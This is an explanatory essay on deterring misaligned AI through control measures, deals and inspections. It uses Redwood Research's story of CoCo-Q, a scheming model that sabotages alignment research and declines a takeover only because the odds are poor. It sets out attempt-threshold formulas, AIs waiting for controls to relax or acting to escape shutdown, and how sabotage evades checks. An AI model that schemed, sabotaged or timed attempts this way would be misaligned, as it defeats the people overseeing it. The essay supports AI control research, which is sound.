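# Deterring a misaligned AI from attempting harm by lowering its chances of success

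## What it means to keep an AI below its attempt threshold

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. A small example is a customer-service system that learns in training to hide complaints instead of resolving them. AI safety researchers worry about larger ones, in which a capable system attempts serious harm, up to taking power from the people who run it. Developers can try to give their systems better goals, and they can put up barriers that would stop an attempt. A third possibility is that an AI that weighs its options never attempts the harm because it expects to fail.

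Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) opens with a short piece of fiction that shows what keeping an AI below its attempt threshold could look like. (Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their goals.) In the story, set in March 2028, an AI company has handed all its software engineering to a model called CoCo-Q. The safety team doesn't know whether the model is hiding anything. CoCo-Q is in fact misaligned and would love to dominate the future. But it knows it has no reasonable chance of seizing power over the company, let alone over humanity, partly because the company does not fully trust it and restricts what it can do. It finds a number of security flaws in its data centre, but concludes that none is promising enough to justify the risk of discovery. It mostly just does its work, and never attempts a takeover during its short tenure.

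In the story, CoCo-Q does commit subtle sabotage, mostly in research on alignment and on the inner workings of models, where other people find the results hard to check. The restrictions keep it from trying anything dramatic, so the company never gets a warning that it is misaligned. In December 2028 the company deploys a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and an AI takeover eventually follows. The Redwood writers use the story to argue that the company should have offered CoCo-Q payment for its honesty and help. The story is useful for thinking about deterrence because deterrence in it prevents dramatic harm but not subtle sabotage, though it is invented and isn't evidence that real models reason this way.

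### Stopping attempts and discouraging them

A control regime is a set of limits, checks and responses meant to keep an AI safe even if it is misaligned. A simple one might give a model access only to the files it needs and require an engineer to review its code before anyone runs it. The regime can prevent harm by stopping an attempt, as when the engineer spots and rejects sabotaged code. It can also make an attempt look not worth starting, so that the model never writes the sabotaged code.

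The claim examined here is that a misaligned AI will often refrain from harm when it thinks the attempt would probably fail. If so, developers can reduce harm by lowering the AI's chances of success, without changing what it wants.

How much protection a safeguard provides depends partly on whether it discourages attempts or only stops them. Suppose the engineer catches half of all sabotaged code. If the model tries every time, the review prevents half the harm, but if the model finds even odds too risky, it won't try and the same review prevents all the harm. A perfect check that the model doesn't know about would stop every attempt without discouraging any.

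Deterrence also works only on a particular kind of agent. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists what must be true of an AI before it would seek power in the way that worries people. It must be able to make plans and choose between them, its behaviour must follow from that planning, and it must carry its plans through. It must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. It must also consider the harmful option. A model that does damage through a blunder, or through a habit left over from training, did not weigh its chances of success, so lowering them would not have changed its behaviour.

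A schemer is the clearest case of an agent that does consider its chances of success. Scheming means hiding misaligned goals while pursuing them strategically. CoCo-Q schemes when it does honest work for months and slips a flaw into a piece of safety research. A coding assistant that openly deletes a failing test so that its program appears to pass is misaligned in a minor way, but it is not scheming, because it does not hide its goals.

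### Thresholds and perceived odds

Carlsmith illustrates how bad the odds must be with the human example of an employee deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She puts her chances at roughly fifty-fifty. If the theft succeeds, she gets about $10 million but has to leave the country and live under another identity. If it fails, she may just be unable to get in, with nobody noticing that she tried, or she may be arrested. She also dislikes lying and stealing. She weighs all this against carrying on with her job.

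Suppose, to add a figure to Carlsmith's case, that she likes her job and would go ahead only if her chance of success were above 90%. That figure is her attempt threshold, the chance of success above which an agent prefers attempting harm to not attempting it. At even odds, she is well below it. A colleague with the same access who expects to lose his job next week might go ahead at 20%. He has a lower fallback value, meaning that he expects less, by his own standards, from making no attempt. A short formula can turn such values into a threshold, but the comparison already shows that a level of security that deters one person may not deter another.

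The employee's fifty-fifty is her perceived odds, meaning her own estimate of her chance of success. Such estimates can be badly wrong. A dummy camera over a shop door lowers a thief's perceived odds without changing the real ones. An AI could also misjudge its odds. It might underrate strong safeguards, and so attempt harm and fail. If it overrates weak ones, it will not try, and its developers may take this as proof that the safeguards are strong.

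An AI's perceived odds of success and its attempt threshold both depend on the particular act. CoCo-Q was below its threshold for a takeover but above it for sabotage, since a subtle flaw in work that is hard to evaluate has a good chance of passing unnoticed. A claim that a control regime keeps an AI below its threshold therefore needs to specify the harm. Developers can lower the perceived odds by restricting access or adding review. They can also raise the threshold by making the AI's life without an attempt better by its own standards, as the payments that Redwood researchers propose are meant to do.

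### Denial and punishment

Much of the vocabulary for discouraging attacks comes from Cold War strategists. The standard source is *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. For Snyder, deterrence acts on an enemy's intentions, while defence acts on the enemy's capability to do damage. This is the same distinction as the one between discouraging an attempt and stopping it.

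Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial discourages an act by making it look likely to fail, as when an army on the border persuades a neighbouring country that an invasion would gain no ground. A bank vault deters theft in the same way. Punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards, which in Snyder's time meant nuclear retaliation. Prison sentences also deter by punishment.

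An attacker would assess threats of punishment and denial differently. Aihito Yamashita compares the two in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, drawing on an earlier paper by Snyder. Threatened punishment involves enormous damage, but the attacker can doubt that it will come, because the defender may well hesitate for fear of being struck in return. The attacker also has trouble estimating how bad the punishment would be. Denial involves less damage, but the defender will almost certainly resist, and the attacker can roughly estimate the losses. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, add some practical advantages of denial. A state can display its defences in exercises more easily than it can display a willingness to punish. Denial also depends less on identifying the attacker afterwards, and if deterrence fails, the state can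 still use its defences against the attack.

These advantages would carry over to an AI company fairly directly. A more basic reason to use denial is that an AI may not fear punishment. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished force that repels, confines or denies access from force that hurts, and observed that hurting works only on a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose. Whether any AI can feel pain is an open question. What it has to lose depends on its goals, and if developers knew those, they would need deterrence much less. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months may have very little to lose. Denial requires less knowledge of the agent, because a failed plan won't get the agent what it wants, whatever that is.

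There are also reasons not to punish AIs even if punishment would work. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith advises great wariness about punishment and distinguishes it from making harmful acts unlikely to succeed. The moral objection is that AIs may have interests that matter for their own sake, and people would be threatening beings they had created and who had no way to leave. The practical objection is that an agent carrying out a threat spends effort making someone else worse off, even when doing so no longer serves any purpose. Carlsmith thinks a future full of powerful agents doing this to one another is about the worst that could happen, and does not want humans to start it.

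Denial and punishment overlap in practice, and Snyder himself said that no absolutely sharp distinction was possible. An army that blocks an invasion also kills invaders. A company that catches a model attempting harm would presumably shut it down or retrain it, and the model might want to avoid that as much as any penalty. Carlsmith draws the line by asking why people take the step. It is the kind of threat to be avoided if they take it only or mainly because the AI does not want it. Retraining a model to correct a fault is not a threat in this sense.

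The blur matters because denial requires more than low odds of success. The lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) define it as persuading an adversary that an attack will not succeed "at anything approaching an acceptable cost". An agent that loses nothing by failing has a reason to try even at one chance in a thousand, and to try again the next day. CoCo-Q held back because it had something to lose if discovered, even if only the chance to continue its quiet sabotage. An AI that is indifferent to punishment may still be deterrable, but only if failing would leave it worse off than not trying.

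### Motives, options and the comparison with crime

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to make an AI safe. Motivation control shapes what the AI wants, for example by training it to dislike deception. Option control shapes what it can do and what would happen if it did, for example by withholding access to the internet. In Carlsmith's view, people who work on alignment have concentrated too much on two extremes, an AI so well-meaning that it could be trusted with any amount of power, or safeguards so strong that they would hold whatever the AI wanted. Most good behaviour in ordinary life falls between these extremes. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and unlikely to succeed and by teaching children that it is wrong. Someone might have a fair chance of robbing the local drug store and getting away with it, but the difficulty is still part of why they don't.

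Lowering an AI's perceived odds of success is a form of option control, and it belongs in that middle ground. It does not require the AI to have good motives, but the AI's motives must make waiting or cooperating better than a probable failure. Developers must also be able to make failure probable, and Carlsmith is cautious about whether they can. A superintelligent AI might find strategies that no human could anticipate or recognise in progress. If it could take over easily and by many different routes, the prospect of failure would hardly affect its decision. Carlsmith therefore expects option control to be most useful with earlier and weaker systems. The Redwood authors consider a similar class of AI, with an upper limit of about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future.

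Criminology is relevant because it has decades of evidence on people who could commit crimes but often don't, such as shop assistants who handle cash and pedestrians who walk past unlocked cars. Researchers can count thefts before and after a change in security, compare streets with and without the change, and ask offenders what they thought their chances were. Nobody can yet do this on any scale with misaligned AIs considering a takeover. The branch of criminology closest to this problem is situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by changing the settings in which it happens. Its central method is opportunity reduction, which means making a harmful act harder, riskier or less rewarding without changing the goals of the person who might commit it. For example, a steering lock makes a car harder to steal but doesn't change the thief's desire for money.

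A thief deterred from stealing one car may take another, which criminologists call displacement. According to the POP Center, a source of policing guidance at Arizona State University, offenders may move to another place or time of day, choose other targets, change their tactics, or switch to another type of crime. A model would be doing the same if it found the company's financial systems well guarded and turned to a poorly guarded research archive. The opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, is a fall in offending beyond the places or targets that the measure protected. For example, cameras in one car park may also reduce thefts in the car park across the road, perhaps because thieves are unsure how far the cameras reach. A developer cannot guard every system equally well, so if displacement is the stronger tendency, a safeguard on one system may do little more than redirect a misaligned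 AI to the next weakest. The safeguard would also protect some other systems if diffusion is stronger.

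## A decision model of when an attempt looks worthwhile

The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats crime as an ordinary choice. In his model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than the utility of using the same time and resources in some other way. Utility measures how good an outcome is by the person's own standards, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Offenders don't necessarily want anything unusual, but they differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose.

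A burglar in Becker's model faces two outcomes. One who escapes conviction has the full proceeds, Y, which include money and any other satisfaction from the crime. One who doesn't has the proceeds minus a penalty, f, which Becker converts into money. If r is the risk of conviction, the expected utility of the burglary is

(1 − r) × U(Y) + r × U(Y − f).

Suppose the burglary brings in $1,000, the penalty is as bad as losing $6,000, and the burglar cares only about the average sum. At a 10% risk of conviction, the burglary is worth $400 on average, which beats a day's work at $150. At a 15% risk, it is worth only $100, so the burglar goes to work. A job paying $450 a day would have had the same effect at the original risk. Becker concluded that offending falls when conviction becomes more likely and when people can earn more legally. The same prison sentence is also a heavier penalty for someone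 with a good job, because they lose more income while serving it.

The burglar's attitude to risk matters too. A risk-averse person prefers a smaller, surer gain to a larger, less likely one of equal or greater average value. A 10% risk of a $6,000 penalty and a 20% risk of a $3,000 penalty cost the same on average, but the first does more to deter a risk-averse burglar and the second does more to deter one who likes risk. Becker noted a common view among judges that the chance of conviction deters more than the size of the sentence, and inferred that offenders must, on balance, like risk. That inference depends on the model, because offenders who give little weight to distant years in prison would show the same pattern.

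### Rough judgments about a particular crime

Few burglars work out averages, and Becker did not assume that offenders have perfect knowledge or calculate instantly. The criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke made these limits central in *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986). Their offenders make choices to gain some benefit, but with little time, limited ability and incomplete information. The book includes studies of shoplifters, robbers, burglars and opioid users, some of which found that many robberies were impulsive. But some robbers avoided burglary because they feared meeting the householder, which is a judgment about risk even without numbers.

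Cornish and Clarke wanted researchers to study one narrowly defined kind of crime at a time. They distinguished burglaries in middle-class suburbs, public housing and wealthy enclaves because these involve different people, motives and methods. They also separated the decision to become involved in a type of crime from the decision to commit a particular one. Upbringing, friends and a need for money may make a person ready to burgle over years, but they usually choose a house quickly, based on the opportunity, the effort and the immediate risks.

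In Redwood Research's story, CoCo-Q makes both kinds of decision. It keeps looking for ways to seize control, but decides against exploiting each security flaw it finds. Safeguards that lower its chances of success affect the second decision, but may not stop it from looking.

Cornish and Clarke concluded that offenders act in a broadly rational way but that expected-utility models fail to capture how they think. *Uncertainty and heuristics in offender decision-making* (Rossmo and Summers, 2022) found that neither rational choice nor expected utility adequately explains offenders' decisions, particularly when drug addiction plays a part. This is a good reason not to use such a model to predict what one person will do on one evening. It is a weaker reason to doubt the model when it predicts only the direction of an effect, such as that a better job or a stronger lock makes burglary less attractive.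 A capable AI might follow Becker's calculation more closely than a burglar does, but nobody knows whether it would.

### The attempt threshold

The same reasoning gives a formula for an AI that is considering harm. Let S be how good success would be by the AI's own goals, F how good failure would be, C its fallback value and p its perceived odds of success. The attempt is worth p × S + (1 − p) × F on average, so the AI prefers to make it when

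p × S + (1 − p) × F > C.

Subtracting F from both sides gives p × (S − F) > C − F. As long as the AI would rather succeed than fail, S − F is positive, and dividing by it gives the attempt threshold:

p* = (C − F)/(S − F).

The AI attempts harm when its chance of success, p, is above a threshold, p*. This threshold is the value to the AI of not trying minus the value of failing, F, divided by the value of succeeding minus F. If the value of not trying is a twentieth of the way from failure to success, the AI needs a chance of success above one in twenty. Denial mainly lowers p, while punishment lowers F, which raises p*.

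Suppose the AI values success at 1, failure at 0 and its fallback at 0.05. It then needs more than a 5% chance of success for an attempt to look worthwhile. If it thinks its chance is 10% and a new safeguard cuts that to 2%, it stops trying. A safeguard that cuts the chance from 40% to 10% makes 30 more attempts in every hundred fail, but it deters none of them, because 10% is still twice the threshold.

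Now let the fallback value fall to 0.005. The threshold drops to 0.5%, and the AI makes the attempt even at 2%. The safeguard is as strong as before, and the AI's estimate of it hasn't changed. With success at 1 and failure at 0, the AI's choice at each level of perceived odds is:

| Fallback value (C) | Threshold (p*) | Odds of 40% | Odds of 10% | Odds of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | attempts | holds back | holds back |
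| 0.05 | 5% | attempts | attempts | holds back |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | attempts | attempts | attempts |

The most important consequence is that better safeguards would hardly discourage an AI that expects its developer to delete or retrain it whatever it does, though they would stop more of its attempts. For this AI, making no attempt is hardly better than failing, so C − F and the threshold are both close to zero. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill give the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI.) If the AI starts making paperclips while people still control it, they will quickly modify it or shut it down. Rebellion is therefore its only hope of making many paperclips, and it has little to lose if the rebellion fails.

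A better fallback does little to deter an attempt unless the AI would lose it by failing. Suppose a developer offers a model something worth 0.05 to it, such as a promise to keep it running. If the model loses this when an attempt fails, C rises to 0.1 while F stays at 0, and the threshold doubles from 5% to 10%. If the developer keeps the promise even after a failed attempt, F rises as well, and the threshold increases only to 5.3%. Unnoticed failures also weaken deterrence. If half of all failed attempts go unnoticed and leave the AI as well off as before, F rises from 0 to 0.025, and the threshold falls from 5% to about 2.6%.

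### Carlsmith's four factors

S, F and C each bundle several things together. Carlsmith separates out four factors that bear on whether an AI would go rogue, which means seeking power in ways its developers did not intend:

- Non-rogue satisfaction is how good the AI finds its best option that doesn't involve going rogue. This is the fallback value, C.
- Ambition is how much the AI values the power it would have after succeeding. This is the main part of S.
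- Inhibition is how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying. This lowers S, and often F as well.
- Failure aversion is how much the AI dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails. This lowers F.

Carlsmith's earlier version of the framework, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, also lists the AI's estimated chance of success, which is p.

For the employee considering stealing $10 million from her company, non-rogue satisfaction is how happy she is with her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million to spend under a false name in another country, which may be much less than she would want it at home. Ambition depends on the kind of success that is actually available. Carlsmith imagines someone who would be glad to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI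 that needed help from other AIs with different goals would have to share what it won, which also lowers S.

The effect of inhibition depends on when the AI has to do the thing it dislikes. If it dislikes lying, having to lie might lower an outcome's value to it by 0.1 on the scale of the worked example. If it has to lie as soon as it begins, this reduction applies whether it succeeds or fails, so S falls to 0.9, F falls to −0.1, and the threshold rises from 5% to 15%. If it would need to lie only in the course of succeeding, F stays at 0 and the threshold rises to just 5.6%. Training an AI to dislike deception should therefore deter it most from plans that begin with deception.

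Failure aversion has a similar effect. If failing were worth −0.05 instead of 0, the threshold would be about 9.5%. But if developers made failure worse on purpose, they would be using punishment, and Carlsmith's objections to punishment would apply.

The formula leaves out a good deal because it puts everything on a single scale and takes an average, whereas Carlsmith assumes only that an AI gives more weight to likelier outcomes. An AI might treat honesty as a rule without exceptions, so that no odds of success would justify breaking it. It might also object to the choice as a whole, rather than to success, failure or the steps in between, as a person may turn down a profitable opportunity because taking it would be greedy.

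The formula also applies only to plans that the AI considers. Many employees have never thought of embezzling from their company and would reject the idea at once if they did. Carlsmith worries more about an AI that resembles a person who feels no guilt but has not noticed that robbing an elderly neighbour would pay. People would then be relying on a very capable system to keep making a mistake. Because the formula describes one choice at one moment, it also leaves out waiting for better odds or trying again.

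### Paying a risk-averse AI

Developers can raise the fallback value by paying the AI for its work and stopping the payments if it rebels. Thornley and MacAskill show that the payment needed depends heavily on the AI's attitude to risk. They first consider a risk-neutral AI that cares only about the expected number of paperclips and can turn any amount of resources into paperclips at a constant rate. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it values an attempt as much as a guaranteed half of the universe, so people would have to offer more than half, even if the AI were certain that they would pay. That payment would turn most of the universe into paperclips and might let the AI seize the rest. The AI might also not believe so large an offer.

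They suggest that companies train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. For a risk-averse AI, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Their main example is an AI with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and e is about 2.718. Utility is 0 at no wealth, about 0.63 at $100 and about 0.98 at $394. It approaches 1 but never passes it, so the whole universe is worth barely more to this AI than $1,000.

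Give this AI a 50% chance of a successful takeover, and let failure leave it with nothing. Rebelling then has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. If the AI cooperates, people promise to pay it x dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep the promise. It will cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

Rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51, and taking logarithms gives x > 100 × ln(51), or about $393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough. In the threshold formula, this offer raises C from 0 to just over 0.5 and the attempt threshold from 0 to just over 50%. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day would be enough.

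More generally, let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that people will pay, and let α, which was 0.01 above, measure how risk-averse it is. The offer must be larger than

(1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)).

If the AI in the example were 90% confident of being paid, it would accept about $81. If it thought payment was no more likely than a successful takeover, it would reject any sum. The credibility of an offer therefore matters far more than its size to an AI like this.

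The exact degree of risk aversion matters less. Thornley and MacAskill also consider an AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse and almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001. It would accept the same deal for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the work of a very capable system. Either way, they advise paying well above the minimum, because developers may misjudge how much an AI trusts them or how likely it thinks a takeover is to succeed, and because AIs may have interests that make fair pay a moral duty.

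Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because it can lead an AI to choose a small theft that will probably succeed over cooperating. Thornley and MacAskill give an AI the choice between cooperating for a 51% chance of $394 and stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI in their main example cooperates, but one about eight times as risk-averse would steal the $10. CoCo-Q's quiet sabotage resembles this theft more than a takeover, because it offers a modest gain at good odds. Risk aversion could therefore deter the most dramatic harms but not sabotage, which it might even encourage.

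### Objections to paying for safety

Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that payment won't deter an AI that is nearly certain of success. Such an AI would have to be even more certain of payment, which may not be achievable. They expect less powerful AIs to come first, including the same AI at an earlier stage of training. These AIs would have reasons to doubt that an attempt would succeed, since an apparent opportunity might be a test and someone might be monitoring them.

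Another objection is that an AI may not believe that people will pay. Developers control almost everything it sees, so they could fake evidence of good faith. Developers and users will probably also make false offers to AIs, for example to test them. Payments due far in the future are even harder to trust, because AI may have transformed society by then. Thornley and MacAskill reply that capable AIs will be good at working out what is true, which helps if people really will pay. Small payments help because the AI will know they cost the company little, and the company can build a record by making them routinely. Companies could also set up legal trusts for the payments and reserve a communication channel in which they never make false offers.

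This reply is stronger for small sums than for large ones, and it depends on companies starting to pay before they need the AI's trust. The formula gives it some further support, because the AI only has to think payment is more likely than a successful takeover. If good safeguards have cut the AI's estimate of its chance of a successful takeover to 1%, the AI in the main example would cooperate for about $11 even if it thought there was only a 10% chance of payment. Strong safeguards therefore reduce the trust that a deal requires. They help much less with a risk-neutral AI, which would want a tenth of the universe given the same estimates.

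It is harder to be sure that an AI is risk-averse. Experiments are needed to find out whether risk aversion learned on small gambles would hold when the AI could gain control of the world. Training could also come too late, because an AI that already wanted vast resources and understood that it was in training might pretend to be risk-averse until deployment. Thornley and MacAskill admit that this would be a serious failure. They hope that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can pretend like this, and they note that an AI could have many different misaligned goals and still be open to payment.

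### Deals with early AIs

Redwood Research proposes deals with misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. An AI company would donate to a foundation whose trustees act for the AI. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, report the security flaws it knows about and not try to take over the company. The AI could spend part of the money once the company had confirmed some of its cooperation, but most would stay in escrow until people could better judge its conduct.

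An early AI has few good alternatives to making an attempt. More capable successors will soon replace it, so it can keep its influence only if one of them gains power and favours its goals. A successor might happen to share those goals, but the company can make that less likely by changing how it trains each model. A successor might reward the early AI for its help, but the two cannot agree on terms in advance. The early AI could also try to shape its successor's goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and even the company failed to give the early AI the goals it intended.

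Weakness lowers the value of an AI's fallback (what it expects if it doesn't attempt a takeover) as well as its odds of success, so weakness alone doesn't guarantee deterrence. If failure is worth 0 and success is worth 1, an AI with a 1% chance of success holds back only if its fallback is worth more than 0.01. A deal can raise the fallback above that threshold, provided that the AI would forfeit the payment by attempting a takeover.

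For many possible goals, this would take few resources. An AI might care about its own well-being, or about a cause such as animal welfare that people could support without giving up control. The Redwood writers think that even an AI that values every extra unit of resources equally might accept a deal. Its chance of takeover is tiny, while its help could greatly reduce the danger from later AIs, so both sides could gain from an agreement.

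A deal could also deter sabotage that is likely to succeed in the short run. If most of CoCo-Q's payment depended on an investigation years later, with better tools and full records, CoCo-Q might get a deliberate flaw in its safety research past the reviewers and still lose the money. This works only if the AI cares about payment that far ahead.

The Redwood writers think trust is the main obstacle. An AI that opens negotiations may reveal that it is misaligned, and the company could use that information and pay nothing. By default, the AI won't even remember the conversation. They therefore want companies to promise compensation for anything an AI reveals while negotiating. The company also has to trust the AI, since it can't check every promise immediately. They are fairly hopeful about this, because delayed payment gives the AI a stake in people staying in control.

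## How waiting, many copies and inspection change the model

The attempt threshold applies to a single AI that has fixed odds of success and chooses between trying once and never trying. In practice, an AI could wait for better odds. Thousands of copies might face the same choice and estimate their chances differently. The people checking an AI's work may also change how often they check depending on how they expect it to behave.

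### Waiting for better odds

Suppose success is worth 1 to an AI, while failure and replacement are both worth 0. The AI puts its chance of success at 2% today and 20% in a year, when it expects to have more access. If it has a 5% chance of still being in use then, waiting is worth 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, while trying now is worth 0.02. It acts now if never trying is worth less than 0.02 to it. If it has a 50% chance of still being in use, waiting is worth 0.10, so it waits.

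The AI's fallback value therefore includes the opportunity to attempt harm later. In the second case, that opportunity raises today's attempt threshold to 10%, so today's controls deter the AI but may only postpone the attempt. A company that relaxed its controls after a year of good behaviour could give the AI the better odds it was waiting for.

Replacing models quickly may instead hasten an attempt, because this AI waits only if it has more than a 10% chance of remaining in use. A plan to tighten controls could also hasten one. If the AI expected its odds of success in a year to be 3% instead of 20%, waiting would give it only a 1.5% chance of success even if it had a 50% chance of remaining in use, which is less than the 2% it has now. But an early attempt may be better for the company than a late one. At 2% odds it would almost certainly fail, and it could serve as a warning shot, a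 failed or limited attempt that reveals the danger in time to act on it.

The AI could also reconsider every month. Waiting another month makes sense if the growth in its chance of success outweighs the risk of losing the opportunity. If its chance would rise from 2% to 2.2% in a month and it has a 5% risk of being replaced before then, waiting gives it a 2.09% chance overall, so it waits. With a 15% risk, waiting gives it a 1.87% chance, so it acts now. Its chance can't keep growing by a tenth every month, because it can't exceed 100%. A patient AI with nothing else to hope for will therefore eventually act, unless the company replaces it first.

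These calculations treat replacement as a total loss for the AI. An AI that expected its successor to share its goals could leave the attempt to the successor, which would probably be more capable. An AI might also accept retraining that changed its goals only slightly. In both cases, the AI has less reason to hurry.

These calculations also assume that a failed attempt ruins the later one. If nobody noticed the failure, the AI could try today and again in a year. In the example where waiting is worth 10%, the AI would do better to try both times if it thought more than about 82% of failed attempts would go unnoticed. Detecting failed attempts therefore matters even when they do no damage.

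### Shutdown as a reason to act

A more formal model comes from Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. A misaligned AI earns one unit of reward in each period that it runs, and people shut it down with probability h in each period. Its patience, γ, is the value it gives to a unit of reward one period from now, compared with a unit today. It can also take over, which costs it something once but removes the risk of shutdown for good. It takes over if the cost is below

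γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

The first term is the reward the AI expects after a takeover, and the second is what it expects from working under human control. If γ is 0.99 and the shutdown risk is 1% per period, the terms are 99 and 50.25, so the AI would give up as much as 48.75 periods of reward to take over. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9, would give up only about 3.74 even if its shutdown risk were 10%.

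From results like these, Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will confront people by default unless it is well aligned or under strong controls. But in the model, a takeover always succeeds and its cost never changes. Waiting therefore can't improve the AI's chances or lower the cost, so its best choice is to act immediately or never. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting did either.

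The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover is certain to succeed. If a failed attempt instead leads to shutdown and has no other downside, the patient AI values cooperating at 50.25 and attempting a takeover at 99 times its chance of success, so it needs a chance of about 51%. If the shutdown risk rises from 1% to 10% per period, cooperating is worth only about 9.2, and the threshold falls to about 9%. The revised model supports the concern about fast replacement, but not the idea that a small risk of shutdown makes an attempt almost inevitable.

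### Errors across many copies

A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. Suppose each copy attempts harm only if it estimates its chance of success to be at least 5%, and the true chance is 1%. A copy with an accurate estimate would not make an attempt. But estimates vary because copies work on different tasks and see different information.

A log-normal distribution is a simple way to describe such errors, because it makes overestimating and underestimating by a factor of two equally likely. If the median estimate is 1% and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.5, about two-thirds of estimates fall between 0.6% and 1.6%. On the log scale, 5% is 3.2 standard deviations above the median, and about 0.06% of estimates are higher than that. In 10,000 independent decisions, about six instances would have estimates above 5% and attempt harm, and the chance that none would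 is about 0.2%. Each attempt still has a 1% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6%.

Lowering the chance of success further is therefore useful even when the typical instance's estimate is already well below its threshold. If a safeguard halves the true chance to 0.5% and the estimates fall with it, attempts become about 300 times rarer. But if the instances disagree more, so that the standard deviation doubles to 1, more than 500 of the 10,000 make an attempt.

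The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a similar problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning scientists can each publish a discovery that may be dangerous. If each follows their own judgement, the one who most overrates the benefits is likely to publish, even if the others think it unwise. Similarly, among copies of a misaligned AI, the most overconfident one acts. This is bad for the AI's goals too, since a failed attempt could expose every other copy. A copy that knew thousands of others had held back would have good reason to doubt its own high estimate of its chances, but it may not know what the others did.

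Copies also run on the same trained model, so they may share an error. In the extreme case, all 10,000 estimates are identical. There is then a 99.94% chance that none of them exceeds the threshold and a 0.06% chance that all of them do, in which case every copy attempts harm. The average number of attempts is still about six. Independent errors would probably produce a few failed attempts for the company to learn from, whereas a shared error might produce no warning before a mass attempt. If many copies acted together, each could also have a better than 1% chance of success.

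Real instances probably fall between these extremes. A misconception from training would affect them all, while a misleading document would affect only those that read it. Years of good behaviour by thousands of instances are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions would be. Saklakov also conjectures, without proof, that a single AI that would gain from seizing power could destabilise a whole group by drawing the others into conflict.

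### When inspectors respond

Becker's burglar faces a fixed risk of conviction. Inspectors, however, have their own reasons to check more or less often. Game theorists study this with inspection games. In an example with invented numbers, an AI can do honest work or sabotage it, and a company can check the work or not:

| | Company checks | Company doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| AI works honestly | Company −1, AI 0 | Company 0, AI 0 |
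| AI sabotages the work | Company −1, AI −9 | Company −20, AI +1 |

If the AI is always honest, the company saves money by not checking. But if the company never checks, the AI does better by sabotaging the work. The company then has a reason to check, which gives the AI a reason to be honest again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the simple inspection game has no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) in which each player always makes the same choice. In equilibrium, both players must choose at random.

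The company has to check just often enough to make the AI indifferent between sabotage and honest work. At a 10% checking rate, sabotage earns the AI 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as honest work. The AI likewise sabotages 5% of its work, which makes the company indifferent between checking and not checking, because the expected loss from an unchecked piece is then 5% of 20, or 1, the same as the cost of a check.

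If the penalty is harsher, so that the AI loses 19 instead of 9 when the company catches it, a 5% checking rate is enough to make the AI indifferent, and the company checks half as often. The AI still sabotages 5% of its work because the company's costs haven't changed. With fewer checks, slightly more sabotage gets through than before. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, used this result to criticise the standard account of deterrence. In equilibrium, a harsher penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it. Tsebelis compared deciding whether to take an umbrella with deciding whether to speed when police may be on patrol, where the police, unlike the rain, may respond to what people do.

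*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) offers this as an explanation for the many field studies in which harsher punishment did not reduce crime. The same logic implies that the inspector's incentives determine the offender's behaviour. If the company in the example gained 20 from each act of sabotage it caught, perhaps because it learned how to prevent others, the AI's sabotage rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%. Cheaper checks would also lower the rate.

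Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that Tsebelis's result holds in some forms of the game but not in others. In a debate between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco argued that the game should have the players meet repeatedly instead of once. An AI company reviews its models' work every day, and a model's later behaviour may depend on whether the company keeps checking, so the company has a reason to continue after a month without problems.

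### Committing to inspections in advance

The result also changes if the company can commit to a checking rate before the AI chooses. Suppose it credibly promises to check a random 11% of all work, however honest the AI seems. The AI would then lose 0.1 on average by sabotaging a task, so it always works honestly. The company loses an average of 0.11 per task through checks, compared with 1 in the original equilibrium. A harsher penalty also becomes useful again, because it lets the company check less. If the AI loses 19 when it is caught, checking 6% of its work is enough.

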